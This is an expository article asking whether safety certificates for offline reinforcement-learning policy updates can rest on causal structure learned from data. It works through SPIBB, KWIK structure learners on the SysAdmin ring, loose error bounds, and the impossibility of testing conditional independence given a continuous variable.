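# Can safety certificates rest on structural assumptions learned from data?

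## What a certificate for a policy update promises, and what structure adds

A safety certificate for a policy update is a statement, computed from data, that a new rule for making decisions will do no worse than some standard, with a cap on how often such statements turn out false. Researchers study these certificates in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about choosing actions over time to collect reward, and mostly in its offline form, where the learner has a fixed record of past decisions and cannot try anything out. The certificates need a lot of data, but far less if the world has structure to exploit, for instance if most of its variables do not influence one another. Often nobody knows that structure for certain, so people infer it from data, sometimes the same data the certificate uses. Researchers disagree about whether a certificate can rest on structure inferred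 this way.

An operator looks after nine computers connected in a ring. Each machine fails occasionally, and much more often when a neighbour is down. At each time step the operator may reboot one machine, and earns money for every machine that is working. For years the operator has rebooted the lowest-numbered machine that is down and logged every step. Now a learning algorithm, run on the log, proposes a different rule, and the operator must decide whether to switch. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, describe this kind of network, a standard test problem called SysAdmin. Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement*, used a nine-machine ring to study a situation much like the operator's, where a process is already running, a log exists, and nobody has written down which machine affects which.

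### The safe-improvement criterion

The usual model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of then moving to state s′. In the ring, a state lists which machines are up, and the ten actions are rebooting one of the nine machines or doing nothing. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

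A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

The baseline policy is the one already in use. It produced the log, and it stays in place if no update earns a certificate. Safe policy improvement then means returning a new policy that satisfies

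Pr( V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where both values refer to the true environment, as Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, write it. The number ζ is the loss that the user will tolerate and δ is the tolerated chance of error. Despite the name, improvement need not happen: a policy slightly worse than the baseline passes if the shortfall stays within ζ.

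The probability here is over the data. The network is fixed, but the log varies by chance, and so does the policy that the algorithm computes from it. If δ is 0.05 and a thousand operators with identical networks each collected a log and ran the same algorithm, at most about fifty should end up with a policy more than ζ worse than the old one. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) apply the guarantee to the algorithm, which returns a bad policy with probability at most δ. On their account, calling a single policy safe expresses a belief about it given the data. *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* instead treats the log as fixed and the probability as a posterior over possible MDPs. That reading needs a prior, and if the prior gives a structure zero probability, no amount of data can raise it. The paper's proof, however, uses error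 bounds of the first kind, where the probability is over the data.

An algorithm that always keeps the baseline policy meets the safety criterion perfectly, as Simão and Spaan (2019) note in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*. The hard part is to return a new policy without first needing an impractical amount of data.

The promise is also only relative to a baseline policy. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this baseline is assumed to be safe, so the promise gives no lower bound on how safe the new policy is. If the operator's old rule lets the network collapse once a month, a certified new rule may do the same.

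### Independence, and how to draw it

X is conditionally independent of Y given Z if, once Z is known, also knowing Y does not change the probabilities for X. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, define this as p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z). Simão and Spaan give an example with three rooms in a row, with temperatures T1, T2 and T3, where the first room shares a wall only with the second. Over a day, T1 and T3 move together because heat passes through the middle room. But once the current T1 and T2 are known, T3 does not help predict the first room's temperature a moment from now. A learner can therefore pool all the past moments at which T1 and T2 had their present values, whatever the third room's temperature was.

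A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. For a system that moves in steps, it has two layers, one for the variables now and one for the same variables at the next step. Guestrin and colleagues draw it for four machines in a one-way ring, where each machine is affected by only one other machine, the one before it. The state of machine 2 at the next step therefore has arrows from two variables, called its parents, which are the current states of machines 1 and 2. A small table gives the probability that machine 2 will be working at the next step: 0.95 if both parents are working, 0.475 if only machine 1 is down, and 1 if the operator reboots machine 2. The diagram is informative because of the arrows it lacks. For example, it has no arrow from machine 3 to machine 2, so rebooting machine 3 now is assumed to make no difference to machine 2 at the next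 step.

An MDP that comes with a graph of this kind is a factored model. Its transition probability is a product with one term per variable:

P(s′ | s, a) = P(x₁′ | parents of x₁, a) × … × P(xₙ′ | parents of xₙ, a)

### Why structure saves data

Nine machines in a ring, each on or off, have 2⁹ = 512 joint states. Without any knowledge of the structure, one has to estimate, for each action, a separate distribution over the 512 next states from each of the 512 starting states, or 512 × 511 = 261,632 numbers. If each machine's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours, those three machines have 2³ = 8 configurations, and each configuration needs one number, the probability that the machine will be on. The whole ring then needs 9 × 8 = 72 numbers. Each logged step is also more informative, because it adds an observation to nine of the 72 entries instead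 of to one of 512 rows.

The effect on a certificate depends on how the algorithm uses the counts. A common method is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. It counts how often each pair of state and action occurs in the log. Where the count falls short of a threshold m, the new policy must copy the baseline's probability for that action; elsewhere it may choose whatever looks best in the estimated model. Simão and Spaan compare the thresholds that the theory requires with and without structure:

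without structure: m = (2/ε²) · ln( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ )

with structure: m = (2n²/ε²) · ln( |Q| 2^k / δ )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of variables, k is the number of values each variable can take, and |Q| is the number of separate small distributions to estimate. The tolerance ε is the error allowed in the estimated transition probabilities, summed over next states.

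For the ring with δ = 0.05, each of the 5,120 state-action pairs needs about 733/ε² observations without structure. With structure, each of 720 entries (nine machines, eight configurations, ten actions) needs about 1,776/ε². Each entry needs more observations because small errors in nine factors add up to a larger error in their product. But there are far fewer entries, and each step adds an observation to nine of them. Real logs don't visit every state-action pair equally often, but if one did, it would need about 3.75 million/ε² steps without structure and 142,000/ε² with it, roughly 26 times fewer. Each additional machine widens the gap because it doubles the number of states.

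Experiments with known structure show savings of this order or better. In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) measured how many logged runs a learner needs before it can guarantee a given reward with confidence 0.9999. This guarantee is a lower bound on the policy's value rather than a comparison with a baseline, but the statistics are much the same. On SysAdmin, a learner that ignored the structure used 1,000,000 runs, while their best method reached the same guarantee with 13,000. An older way of bounding the errors needed 750,000 runs with the same structure, so a good part of the saving came from better statistics.

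Structure also lets an algorithm evaluate actions that were never taken in a given state. The operator's rule always reboots the lowest-numbered failed machine, so when machines 2 and 7 are both down, the log never contains a reboot of machine 7. An algorithm that ignores structure has to copy the old policy there, while one that uses it can learn from reboots of machine 7 in other states. Simão and Spaan tested this on an eight-machine ring with a deterministic baseline, and only the algorithms that used the structure found any improvement. This may be the most valuable benefit of structure, but it is also where the certificate depends most on the structure being correct, because the log has no observation of that action in that state that could expose a mistake.

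Even with structure, these certificates can be very loose. In SPIBB's guarantee, the tolerated loss ζ contains the term 4εVmax/(1 − γ), where Vmax is the largest possible value. With γ = 0.99, even ε = 0.01 gives four times Vmax, more than any policy could lose. In practice, researchers set the threshold m by hand. In the nine-machine experiments of *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement*, the algorithm without structure used m = 100, for which the formula above gives ε of about 2.7 (at δ = 0.05), although the summed error between two distributions can never exceed 2. Those experiments are good evidence of how the algorithms behave, but they don't demonstrate a certificate with a meaningful ζ. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses a tighter bound and still computes a tolerated loss of about 2,895 reward units on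 Taxi, another standard test problem. Nearly all of this work is also "tabular", with a separate entry for every state, though *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to online learning with world models, which are learned models of how the environment responds.

### What a certificate may assume, and on whose word

The factored model is only one of several structural assumptions that a certificate may use.

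- Factored transitions. This is really two claims: that each variable depends only on its parents, and that, given the present state and action, the variables' next values are independent of one another.
- The Markov property, usually together with stationarity, meaning that the probabilities do not drift over time. Even methods that use no graph need something like it. Thomas and colleagues assume a stationary process, possibly one whose state is only partly visible, and warn that their guarantees are only approximate where this fails.
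- No hidden common cause. Suppose two machines each fail 5% of the time and, unknown to the modeller, share a power supply. The table for each machine can be exactly right and the model still wrong: independence puts the chance of both failing at 0.25%, and the true figure could be as high as 5%.
- Irrelevance of some variables, which lets the learner drop them altogether, like the third room's temperature when only the first room matters and the second room's is on record at each step.
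- Shared or impossible transitions. Engelen and colleagues treat cases where the same component fails with the same probability in many different states. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the user knows which transitions can occur at all, though not how often.

Such assumptions come from three sources. Some are known by design. Whoever programmed a simulated ice rink with a single slip probability knows that it is the same everywhere, and Engelen and colleagues needed up to two orders of magnitude less data when they used such knowledge to pool observations. Pooling carries a risk even when the assumption is true, because one unlucky estimate affects many state-action pairs at once, and the worst runs in some of their experiments got worse. Other assumptions come from expert judgment. That works for three rooms, but *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* is motivated by the problem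 that an expert can hardly supply the exact structure when there are many variables. The rest are inferred from data. One family of methods, which Shah and Peters describe, runs many conditional independence tests and builds the graph from the results. Other methods compare candidate sets of parents by how well they predict.

The routes are not always distinct in practice. A wiring diagram, for example, counts as knowledge by design, but it may well leave out the shared power supply. The routes do affect δ differently. Structure known by design is a premise of the probability statement, so δ does not cover the risk that it is wrong. The same is true of an expert's opinion, which also comes with no error rate. Structure inferred from data is the outcome of a chance process, so δ ought to include the risk of having inferred it wrongly.

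### How errors add up

By the union bound, if one step of a procedure fails with probability at most δ₁ and another with probability at most δ₂, then at least one fails with probability at most δ₁ + δ₂, whether or not the failures are related. Thomas and colleagues give the example of testing two candidate policies on the same data, each at error rate δ, where the chance of wrongly approving one can be as high as 2δ. In Simão and colleagues' setting, the algorithm must estimate the unknown baseline policy from the log, which raises the bound on the total failure probability from δ to δ + 2δ′, where δ′ governs the extra estimation step.

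By the same bound, all 720 entries of the ring's model are correct with probability at least 0.95 if each is wrong with probability at most 0.05/720. The number of observations needed per entry grows only logarithmically with the number of entries. By Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound that Galesloot and colleagues use, estimating one probability to within 0.05 takes 738 observations at error rate 0.05 and 2,054 at 0.05/720.

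In principle, learning the structure adds one more term to the error budget. Let δ_structure be the chance that the inferred graph is wrong, and δ_policy the chance that the certificate fails when computed with the correct graph. The overall error is then at most δ_structure + δ_policy, even if both steps use the same log. This bound is useful only if δ_structure can be reliably quantified. There are four main views on whether it can be, and on what to do if it can't.

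- A certificate can cover the learned structure along with the policy, because structure-learning methods with proven error rates exist and their failure probability simply joins the sum.
- Data alone cannot establish independence, since Shah and Peters proved that, when the conditioning variable is continuous and nothing else restricts the distribution, no valid test detects any dependence more often than it raises false alarms.
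- Learned structure may guide the search for a better policy, but the certificate should come from a separate test whose validity does not depend on that structure, such as the held-out safety test in the high-confidence policy improvement of Thomas and colleagues.
- The certificate must hold under every structure that the data leave open, so that the new policy has to pass even under the least favourable of them.

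## The view that learned structure can be certified together with the policy

The most direct way to handle inferred structure is to include its error in the same error budget as everything else. In *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement*, Simão and Spaan do this for a process like the operator's ring of machines. Their method has three layers: an algorithm that ignores structure, a version that receives the correct structure from the user, and a version that infers the structure from the log. The approach is attractive mainly because the safety argument hardly changes between the layers.

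### Copying the baseline where the log is thin

The bottom layer is baseline bootstrapping, which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. It addresses a failure that can occur when a learner estimates an MDP from the log and then computes the best policy for that estimate. The baseline takes some actions very rarely, so even a large log contains state-action pairs that occur only once or twice. If one of those rare attempts happened to go well, the pair gets a high estimated value, and the computed policy favors it. Laroche and colleagues ran such a learner 100,000 times on a grid with 25 states and four actions. It beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large logs.

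Baseline bootstrapping removes that opportunity by copying the baseline policy's probability for every state-action pair that falls below the threshold m. In each state, it gives the remaining probability to whichever other action has the highest value in the estimated model. The algorithm then re-evaluates the policy and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

For example, suppose that in some state the baseline reboots machine 2 with probability 0.7, reboots machine 5 with probability 0.2 and does nothing with probability 0.1, and that the log has too few reboots of machine 5 in that state. The new policy must keep the probability of rebooting machine 5 at 0.2, even if the few logged reboots turned out well by chance. It puts the other 0.8 entirely on rebooting machine 2 or entirely on doing nothing.

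An earlier theorem applied only if every pair in the problem reached the threshold. Laroche and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds however many pairs fall short, because the policy doesn't change on those pairs. If the log is empty, the algorithm returns the baseline.

The second layer assumes that the structure is known and counts observations of table entries. In the nine-machine ring, the algorithm treats "reboot machine 2 in this state" as known only when it has enough observations of all nine relevant entries, one for each machine's next value. Simão and Spaan use a lemma showing that if each of n estimated factors is within ε/n of its true value, their product is within ε of the true product. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

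### Learners that can decline to answer

For the third layer, the algorithm replaces the tables with "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learners, because nobody has said which variables belong in the tables. Li, Littman and Walsh set out this framework in *Knows What It Knows*. A KWIK learner answers each question with either a prediction or "I do not know". With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it returns is within ε of the truth. The definition also limits how many times it may return "I do not know", which rules out a learner that never makes a prediction.

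Li and colleagues designed the framework for settings where a learner's exploration affects which examples it sees. In these settings, "I do not know" usually prompts exploration. Many algorithms treat an unexplored action as if it were very rewarding, so that the agent tries it. *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* uses the same learners, but where one returns "I do not know", the new policy copies the baseline instead of exploring.

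In the nine-machine ring, the full algorithm runs as follows.

1. Create one learner for each combination of a variable and an action, which makes 9 × 10 = 90 learners. Each receives only the logged steps in which the operator took its action.
2. For every state and action, ask the nine relevant learners for the distribution of their machine's next value.
3. If any of the nine returns "I do not know", mark the pair, so that the new policy must copy the baseline there.
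4. Otherwise, multiply the nine predictions to get the distribution over next states.
5. Compute the best policy for the resulting model, subject to the copying rule.

The limit on "I do not know" answers matters less offline than it does for an exploring agent, because the log is fixed and any configuration missing from it will stay unknown however long the learner runs. A poor log therefore makes the algorithm less useful but no less safe.

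### Two ways to find the parents

The remaining step is to build a KWIK learner that isn't given the parents of its variable. The paper takes two such learners from earlier work on exploration. Both require d, the maximum number of parents any variable can have, and both treat every set of d variables as a candidate parent set. With nine machines and d = 3, there are 84 candidates. For machine 5, the correct one contains machines 4, 5 and 6.

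The first procedure, which the paper calls SL, tests each candidate by combining it with every other candidate. To test {4, 5, 6}, SL combines it with another candidate, such as {1, 2, 3}, and finds all logged steps in which those six machines were in their present condition. From these steps it estimates how often machine 5 was working at the next step. It repeats this for all 83 alternatives. If {4, 5, 6} contains the true parents, the extra machines are irrelevant and all 83 estimates should agree up to sampling noise. SL accepts a candidate if every combination has at least m observations and no two estimates differ by more than a tolerance ε₁. If no candidate passes, it returns "I do not know".

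Suppose a wrong candidate, say {3, 4, 5}, passes this test. One of the sets it was combined with was {4, 5, 6}, and the estimate from that combination is accurate because it takes the true parents into account. All the other estimates had to agree with it. So whichever estimate SL returns is close to the truth even though the graph is wrong, and that accuracy matters a great deal for the certificate.

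In the k-meteorologists algorithm, each candidate set predicts the variable's next value from its own d variables. When two candidates disagree on a logged step, the algorithm adds each one's squared error to a running total, where the error is one minus the probability that the candidate gave to what happened. After c disagreements between the same two candidates, it discards the one with the larger total. For a new question, it returns the average of the surviving candidates' predictions if each survivor has at least m relevant observations and the predictions agree to within ε₁. Otherwise it returns "I do not know". Here too, a wrong candidate may survive without doing harm as long as the true one also survives, because the algorithm requires the two to agree.

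That last condition depends on the true parents having the smaller squared error in the long run. This holds for a variable with two values, such as a machine that is up or down, but it can fail for a variable with more values if one uses the paper's error formula as given. Suppose a variable has five values. When its parent is off, the next value is always the first; when the parent is on, the first value has probability 0.8 and the other four have 0.05 each. If the parent is on half the time, a forecaster that uses the parent has an average squared error of 0.1063, and one that ignores it has 0.1041. Given enough data, the algorithm would reject the correct candidate. The Brier score is an easy fix, because it also penalises the probability given to outcomes that didn't happen and so always favours the true probabilities, but the example shows that the guarantee can depend on small details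 of the learner.

### How the error budget absorbs the structure

*Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* proves its guarantee in two steps. Proposition 1 concerns the model. If the learners are KWIK learners, then

Pr( ‖P(· | s, a) − P̂(· | s, a)‖₁ ≤ ε for every pair (s, a) that is not copied ) ≥ 1 − δ

where P is the true transition distribution, P̂ is the estimate and the double bars stand for the summed difference over all next states. The proof gives each learner an accuracy target of ε/n and a failure probability of δ/(n|A|), where n is the number of variables and |A| the number of actions. For the ring with δ = 0.05, each of the 90 learners may fail with probability 0.05/90, or about 0.0006. By the union bound, the chance that any of them fails is at most 90 times that, which is δ again. If none fails, all factors are within ε/n and their product is within ε.

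Theorem 1 then puts this result into the proof by Laroche and colleagues, in place of their own bound on the model's error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline, where

ζ = 4εVmax/(1 − γ) − [ V(new, M̂) − V(baseline, M̂) ]

and M̂ is the estimated model. The first term allows for errors in the model. The bracket is the improvement that the model predicts. It is never negative, because the baseline is itself one of the policies that the copying rule permits. A large predicted improvement therefore makes the promise stronger.

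The two parts of the budget sketched earlier, δ_structure and δ_policy, merge here because a KWIK learner's failure probability covers bad predictions from any cause, including a wrong graph. The algorithm only has to establish that leaving machine 3 out changes the prediction for machine 5 by less than the tolerance, not that machine 3 has no influence on it. If the influence is real but tiny, the learner may miss it, but the certificate remains valid because ε already allows for an error of that size. This is the best argument for the view, and it partly answers the worry that data can never prove exact independence, since the certificate doesn't require it.

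However, one step of the algorithm doesn't fit the proof. For a copied pair there is no prediction to put into the model, so the algorithm sets all transition probabilities out of that pair to zero, and the model leaves out any later rewards. Suppose the baseline chooses between two routes with equal probability. The first leads to a reward of 1. The second leads to a crossing where the baseline picks evenly among ten actions, each of which leads to a reward of 100 one step later. With m = 1,000 and 5,000 logged visits to the crossing, each of the ten actions has about 500 observations, so all ten are marked and the model assigns the second route a value of zero. The choice between routes has plenty of data, so the algorithm can change it, and the new policy always takes the first route. Its value is 1, against 50.5 for the baseline (ignoring discounting). Scaling up m and the log by the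 same factor makes ε as small as one likes but doesn't reduce the loss. Laroche and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the observed frequencies for copied pairs in their model, and the structure-learning version could probably do the same.

A related algorithm relaxes the copying rule so that the policy may change a little everywhere, and its published safety proof has a larger gap. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that the proof rests on an assumption that fails for some MDPs at every discount factor. When they tested the assumption on randomly generated MDPs, they found no case where it held throughout at discount factors above 0.6. By then, two other works had repeated the claim that the algorithm was provably safe.

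### What the proof takes for granted

The learners discover which variables matter, but only within limits that the user has to supply.

The argument requires finitely many states, so that the same configuration of parents can recur often enough to be counted. With continuous variables, exact configurations generally never recur, and the argument fails. The list of variables must also be complete. If machine 5 depends on the room temperature and the log doesn't record it, no candidate set contains all its true parents.

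The same thing happens if the cap d is too low. Suppose the user sets d = 2 for the ring. SL loses the one accurate estimate that all the others had to match. The k-meteorologists algorithm may discard every candidate except the least inaccurate one. With no other candidate left to compare it with, the learner will return its predictions without signalling any uncertainty. A higher cap is safer but requires more computation. With 30 variables and d = 5, there are 142,506 candidates, and SL has to compare combinations of up to ten variables at a time. Neither procedure checks whether the cap is right.

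The assumption that seems hardest to defend is that the variables move independently of one another, given the present state and action. Each learner predicts a single variable, and the algorithm multiplies these predictions without ever comparing the next values of two machines. If the two machines with a shared power supply each fail 5% of the time, and always together, both learners can be exactly right while the product of their predictions is still off by 0.19 in summed difference. Proposition 1 with ε = 0.1 would then be false, no matter how long the log. The effect on a policy's value is a separate matter, but δ does not cover this failure. The published algorithm does not test for such dependence, though a user could do so by comparing next values directly, which would add comparisons to the union bound.

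Finally, the experiments take the reward function as known, and the theory supposes that the baseline itself produced the log.

### The experiments

*Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* compares the two learners on three simulated problems: Taxi, a standard navigation task with four variables; SysAdmin, with nine machines in a ring; and Stock-Trading, with three sectors of two stocks each. It also runs three algorithms for comparison: one that ignores structure, one that is given the correct structure, and one that is given the correct structure but has no safety rule. In each run, the baseline generates a log of a given size, each algorithm computes a policy from that log, and the paper estimates the policy's performance from 1,000 simulated trials. It repeats this 50 times for each log size and reports the average and the 1% and 99% quantiles.

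The clearest result is on Stock-Trading, where the algorithm needed about 50 trajectories of 40 steps to find the optimal policy when given the correct structure. It needed about 200 with the k-meteorologists learner and about 10,000 without structure. Learning the structure therefore took about four times as much data as knowing it, but only about a fiftieth as much as ignoring it. The three algorithms compared similarly on SysAdmin.

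On Taxi, the learners did slightly worse than the algorithm that ignores structure. A graph of parents doesn't capture the independence in Taxi well, so there was little to gain, and the search for parents still used up data. The k-meteorologists learner was the slower of the two because it needs many disagreements before it can safely discard a candidate. On this evidence, a user who doesn't know whether a problem factors well risks only a modest loss of efficiency.

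The paper also reports how many true parents the learners missed. On SysAdmin and Stock-Trading, both learners chose candidates that lacked many parents when the log was small. As the log grew, the k-meteorologists learner improved abruptly once all of its comparisons could reach the required number of disagreements, while SL improved, got worse and improved again.

SL's odd curve comes from a change to its test. Some configurations never occur on Taxi, so SL could never have collected the required m observations for every combination and would have returned "I do not know" forever. The modified test compares only configurations that appear in the log at least once. With a small log, SL therefore skips many comparisons and accepts candidates easily. As new configurations appear, it returns "I do not know" again until it has enough data on those too. The change is a sensible engineering choice,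 but it removes the property that made SL safe. A wrong candidate was harmless only because SL compared it with the true parents, and SL may now skip that comparison. Theorem 1 covers only KWIK learners, and the paper doesn't show that the relaxed SL is still one.

Two features of the set-up make the safety results look better than they might elsewhere. First, the baseline in all three problems is a softened version of the optimal policy, which takes every action in every state with some probability, so the log covers everything to some extent. The tests therefore leave out untried actions, where a certificate depends most on the graph. Simão and Spaan did test a deterministic baseline, but in that test the algorithm had the correct structure. Second, with only 50 repetitions, the 1% quantile is roughly the worst run, and even 50 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate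 of nearly 6% (at 95% confidence).

### Thresholds in the theorem and in the experiments

The theorem's guarantee applies to thresholds that follow from ε and δ. The paper's experiments used other thresholds, chosen to reduce the data needed "while keeping a safe behavior". The table compares the two for the nine-machine ring with δ = 0.05, using the earlier formulas.

| Algorithm | Required at ε = 0.1 | Required at ε = 0.0025 | Used in the experiment |
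|---|---|---|---|
| No structure, per state-action pair | about 73,000 | about 117 million | 100 |
| Known structure, per table entry | about 178,000 | about 284 million | 10 |
| Learned structure, per configuration | at least 133,000 | at least 212 million | 10 |

The figures for learned structure are a minimum, since the paper gives no formula for its learners. They come from applying the same error bound to a single two-valued machine, with the accuracy ε/9 and failure probability δ/90 that the proof assigns to each learner, and leave out everything needed to compare candidates.

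The experiments used γ = 0.99, which makes the error term in ζ equal to 400εVmax. In SysAdmin, the operator earns money and never loses any, so values lie between zero and Vmax, and no policy can be more than Vmax worse than another. The column for ε = 0.0025 shows the point at which the error term equals this largest possible loss. At any larger ε, the error term alone exceeds it, and the predicted improvement can offset at most Vmax of the error term. At ε = 0.1, the error term is 40 times Vmax.

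Solving the formula for known structure for ε, with a threshold of 10, gives about 13, far above the possible maximum of 2. SL's tolerance also allows a large error, even if every count were infinite. The SysAdmin experiment used ε₁ = 0.20, so SL could accept estimates for one machine that differed by that much. Nine such errors may add up to 1.8, close to the maximum.

The required log would also be very long. With known structure and ε = 0.1, it would need about 14 million evenly spread steps, or 355,000 trajectories of the length used in the experiment.

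Some of this comes from loose bounds, and tighter ones have since appeared. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) treats a transition with many possible outcomes as a chain of two-way choices: whether the next state is the first one, if not, whether it is the second, and so on. The chain exists only in the proof, and the algorithm stays the same. The number of observations required per pair then grows with the logarithm of the number of states, rather than in proportion to the number of states. For the ring at ε = 0.1, it falls from 73,000 to about 4,400.

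This reduces the theoretical saving from known structure for nine machines from a factor of 26 to 1.6. At 4,400 observations per pair, the algorithm that ignores structure needs about 23 million evenly spread steps, against 14 million with known structure. The saving grows with the ring, to a factor of about 8 for twelve machines, because each added machine still doubles the number of states. The experiments by Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that the bound for known structure is also loose, so the true saving for nine machines is probably larger than 1.6. But on small problems, much of the theoretical advantage came from a loose bound for the algorithm that ignores structure.

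Even the improved bounds are far from practical. For a problem with 100 states and a discount factor of 0.95, Wienhöft and colleagues still need more than 10 million observations per pair to guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of Vmax with 90% confidence. They call this infeasible and set the threshold by hand, as Laroche and colleagues had done. Scholl and colleagues calculated that baseline bootstrapping would need 1,832,114 observations per pair to give a useful guarantee in a task with 25 states. They left the algorithm out of that experiment because it would have returned the baseline every time.

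A defender of the approach can reply, with evidence, that these are worst-case bounds and that actual behaviour is much better. Scholl and colleagues tested two other algorithms with settings that give a meaningful guarantee, and found no violations of the bounds in 10,000 runs. With 100,000 logged steps, the guaranteed value for one of them was at least 21.5, while the worst 1% of its runs averaged 30.4, slightly above the baseline's 29.5. Because the guarantee is so loose, there is a lot of room to use smaller thresholds.

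How much room there is varies, though, and has to be found by experiment. In the grid experiments by Laroche and colleagues, thresholds of 10 or less were not completely safe when a random policy had produced the log and the log held 20 trajectories or fewer. Both structure learners used a threshold of 10 on SysAdmin, and the researchers could find out that it was enough there because they had a simulator in which to run the new policies. An operator with one log and a live network can't test the threshold this way, because the certificate is supposed to come before any new policy is run.

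The theorem and the experiments support different claims. The theorem, once its treatment of copied pairs is repaired, shows that a certificate can cover learned structure in a finite problem with a correct cap on parents and no shared causes. The experiments show that an algorithm of the same form, with thresholds thousands of times smaller, worked well on three simulated problems. To rely on the stated δ, an operator would need the theorem's guarantee to hold at the data sizes used in the experiments, and so far there is no example of that.

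### When the structure is known

Some of the difficulty does not come from learning the structure, as Engelen and colleagues show. They pool observations using structure that the user knows in advance, such as the single slip probability of the ice rink. The safety proof needs no additions, because two pooled experiments with the same probability are equivalent to one longer experiment. The method uses no data to find the structure, and the user does not have to guess a cap or discard any candidates.

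Known structure can help even before any data is used. If the user knows which transitions are possible, the algorithm can compute the best and worst possible outcomes of each action. An action whose best case is worse than another action's worst case can't be part of an optimal policy, so the algorithm removes it before using the log. On Taxi and a version of Pac-Man, this step alone reduced the data needed by up to two orders of magnitude. A learner that infers the possible transitions from a log couldn't safely do the same, because a transition missing from the log may be rare rather than impossible.

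Yet the guarantees are loose even here. Engelen and colleagues also set their thresholds by hand and then compute the resulting tolerated loss, ζ. One of their tests is a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable bias. Each round is worth between −1 and 1, so no policy can be more than 40 points worse than another. With a threshold of 200, ζ was 41.36, so the certificate ruled out no possible loss. With a threshold of 1,000, ζ was 19.09, which is a real guarantee but still permits a loss of nearly half the range. The higher threshold also suppressed the bad runs that pooling had made worse, and it kept most of the saving in data.

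## The view that independence cannot be established from data

The learners in *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* rely on configurations that recur in the log. If failures also depend on the temperature of the server room, and the log records it as a real number, no configuration recurs. According to the view that data cannot establish independence, such a log, however long, cannot show that two variables are independent given a continuous third one unless someone first restricts which distributions are possible. The view is supported by a theorem about all procedures, so a better algorithm would not remove the limit.

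### What a valid test promises

In a statistical test, the analyst rejects a claim, called the null hypothesis, only if the data are strong enough evidence against it. In conditional independence testing, the null hypothesis is normally that X and Y are independent given Z. The test is a rule for whether to reject this hypothesis based on n observations of X, Y and Z. Its level, α, is an upper bound on the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, and its power is the probability of rejecting a false one. A rule that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time has level 0.05 and power 0.05, so a test is only worth running if its power exceeds its level.

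A very large family of distributions satisfies "X and Y are independent given Z". In *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, Sutherland (2026) describes three ways the cap can apply to that family, from strongest to weakest.

- Finite-sample level: at every sample size, the test rejects with probability at most α under every null distribution.
- Uniform asymptotic level: the highest rejection probability over all null distributions falls to α in the limit, so beyond some sample size the test is nearly valid whatever the distribution.
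- Pointwise asymptotic level: for each null distribution taken separately, the rejection probability falls to α in the limit. Some distributions may take far longer than others, without any bound.

If a test has only a pointwise guarantee, then at every sample size there may be a null distribution that it rejects more than half the time. A certificate with δ = 0.05 has to be valid for the log the operator actually has, so it needs a test with a finite-sample level. A uniform asymptotic level is nearly as good, because a small adjustment turns it into a finite-sample one. Most commonly used tests have only a pointwise guarantee.

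### The theorem

Shah and Peters proved the central result for distributions that have a density, which is the usual meaning of "continuous". Fix any sample size n, any α between 0 and 1, and any test, including tests that use random numbers. If

Pr(test rejects) ≤ α under every distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z,

then

Pr(test rejects) ≤ α under every distribution in which they are not.

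So a valid test has no more power than the rule that ignores the data, against any kind of dependence, however strong, and for every n. This remains true if all the variables are known to lie within fixed bounds, and also if the test has only a uniform asymptotic level. Only Z has to be continuous, so the theorem applies even when X and Y record whether each of two machines is up or down and Z is the room temperature.

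Ordinary independence, with no third variable, is much easier to test. The analyst shuffles the X values among the observations many times and checks whether the association in the real data is stronger than in 95% of the shuffles. If X and Y are independent, the real pairing is as likely as any shuffled one, so the test is valid for any distribution. This doesn't work when Z is continuous, because moving an X value to another observation also pairs it with a different Z value.

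### Hiding information in the digits of Z

For a simple example of the difficulty, let Z be uniform between 0 and 1, and let X and Y both equal the fortieth binary digit of Z. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, because the exact value of Z fixes X and knowing Y adds nothing. But an analyst who uses only the first 20 binary digits of Z, about six decimal places, finds that X and Y always agree and that Z seems unrelated to either. The data would look the same if a single coin toss set both X and Y and Z were irrelevant, in which case X and Y would be dependent given Z. A test that detects the dependence in the coin-toss case will also wrongly reject conditional independence in the original case.

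*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a noisier version. It makes two variables by adding separate random noise to the same digit, the thirtieth decimal digit of a normally distributed variable. With the paper's parameters, their correlation is about 0.89, all of which comes from the digit.

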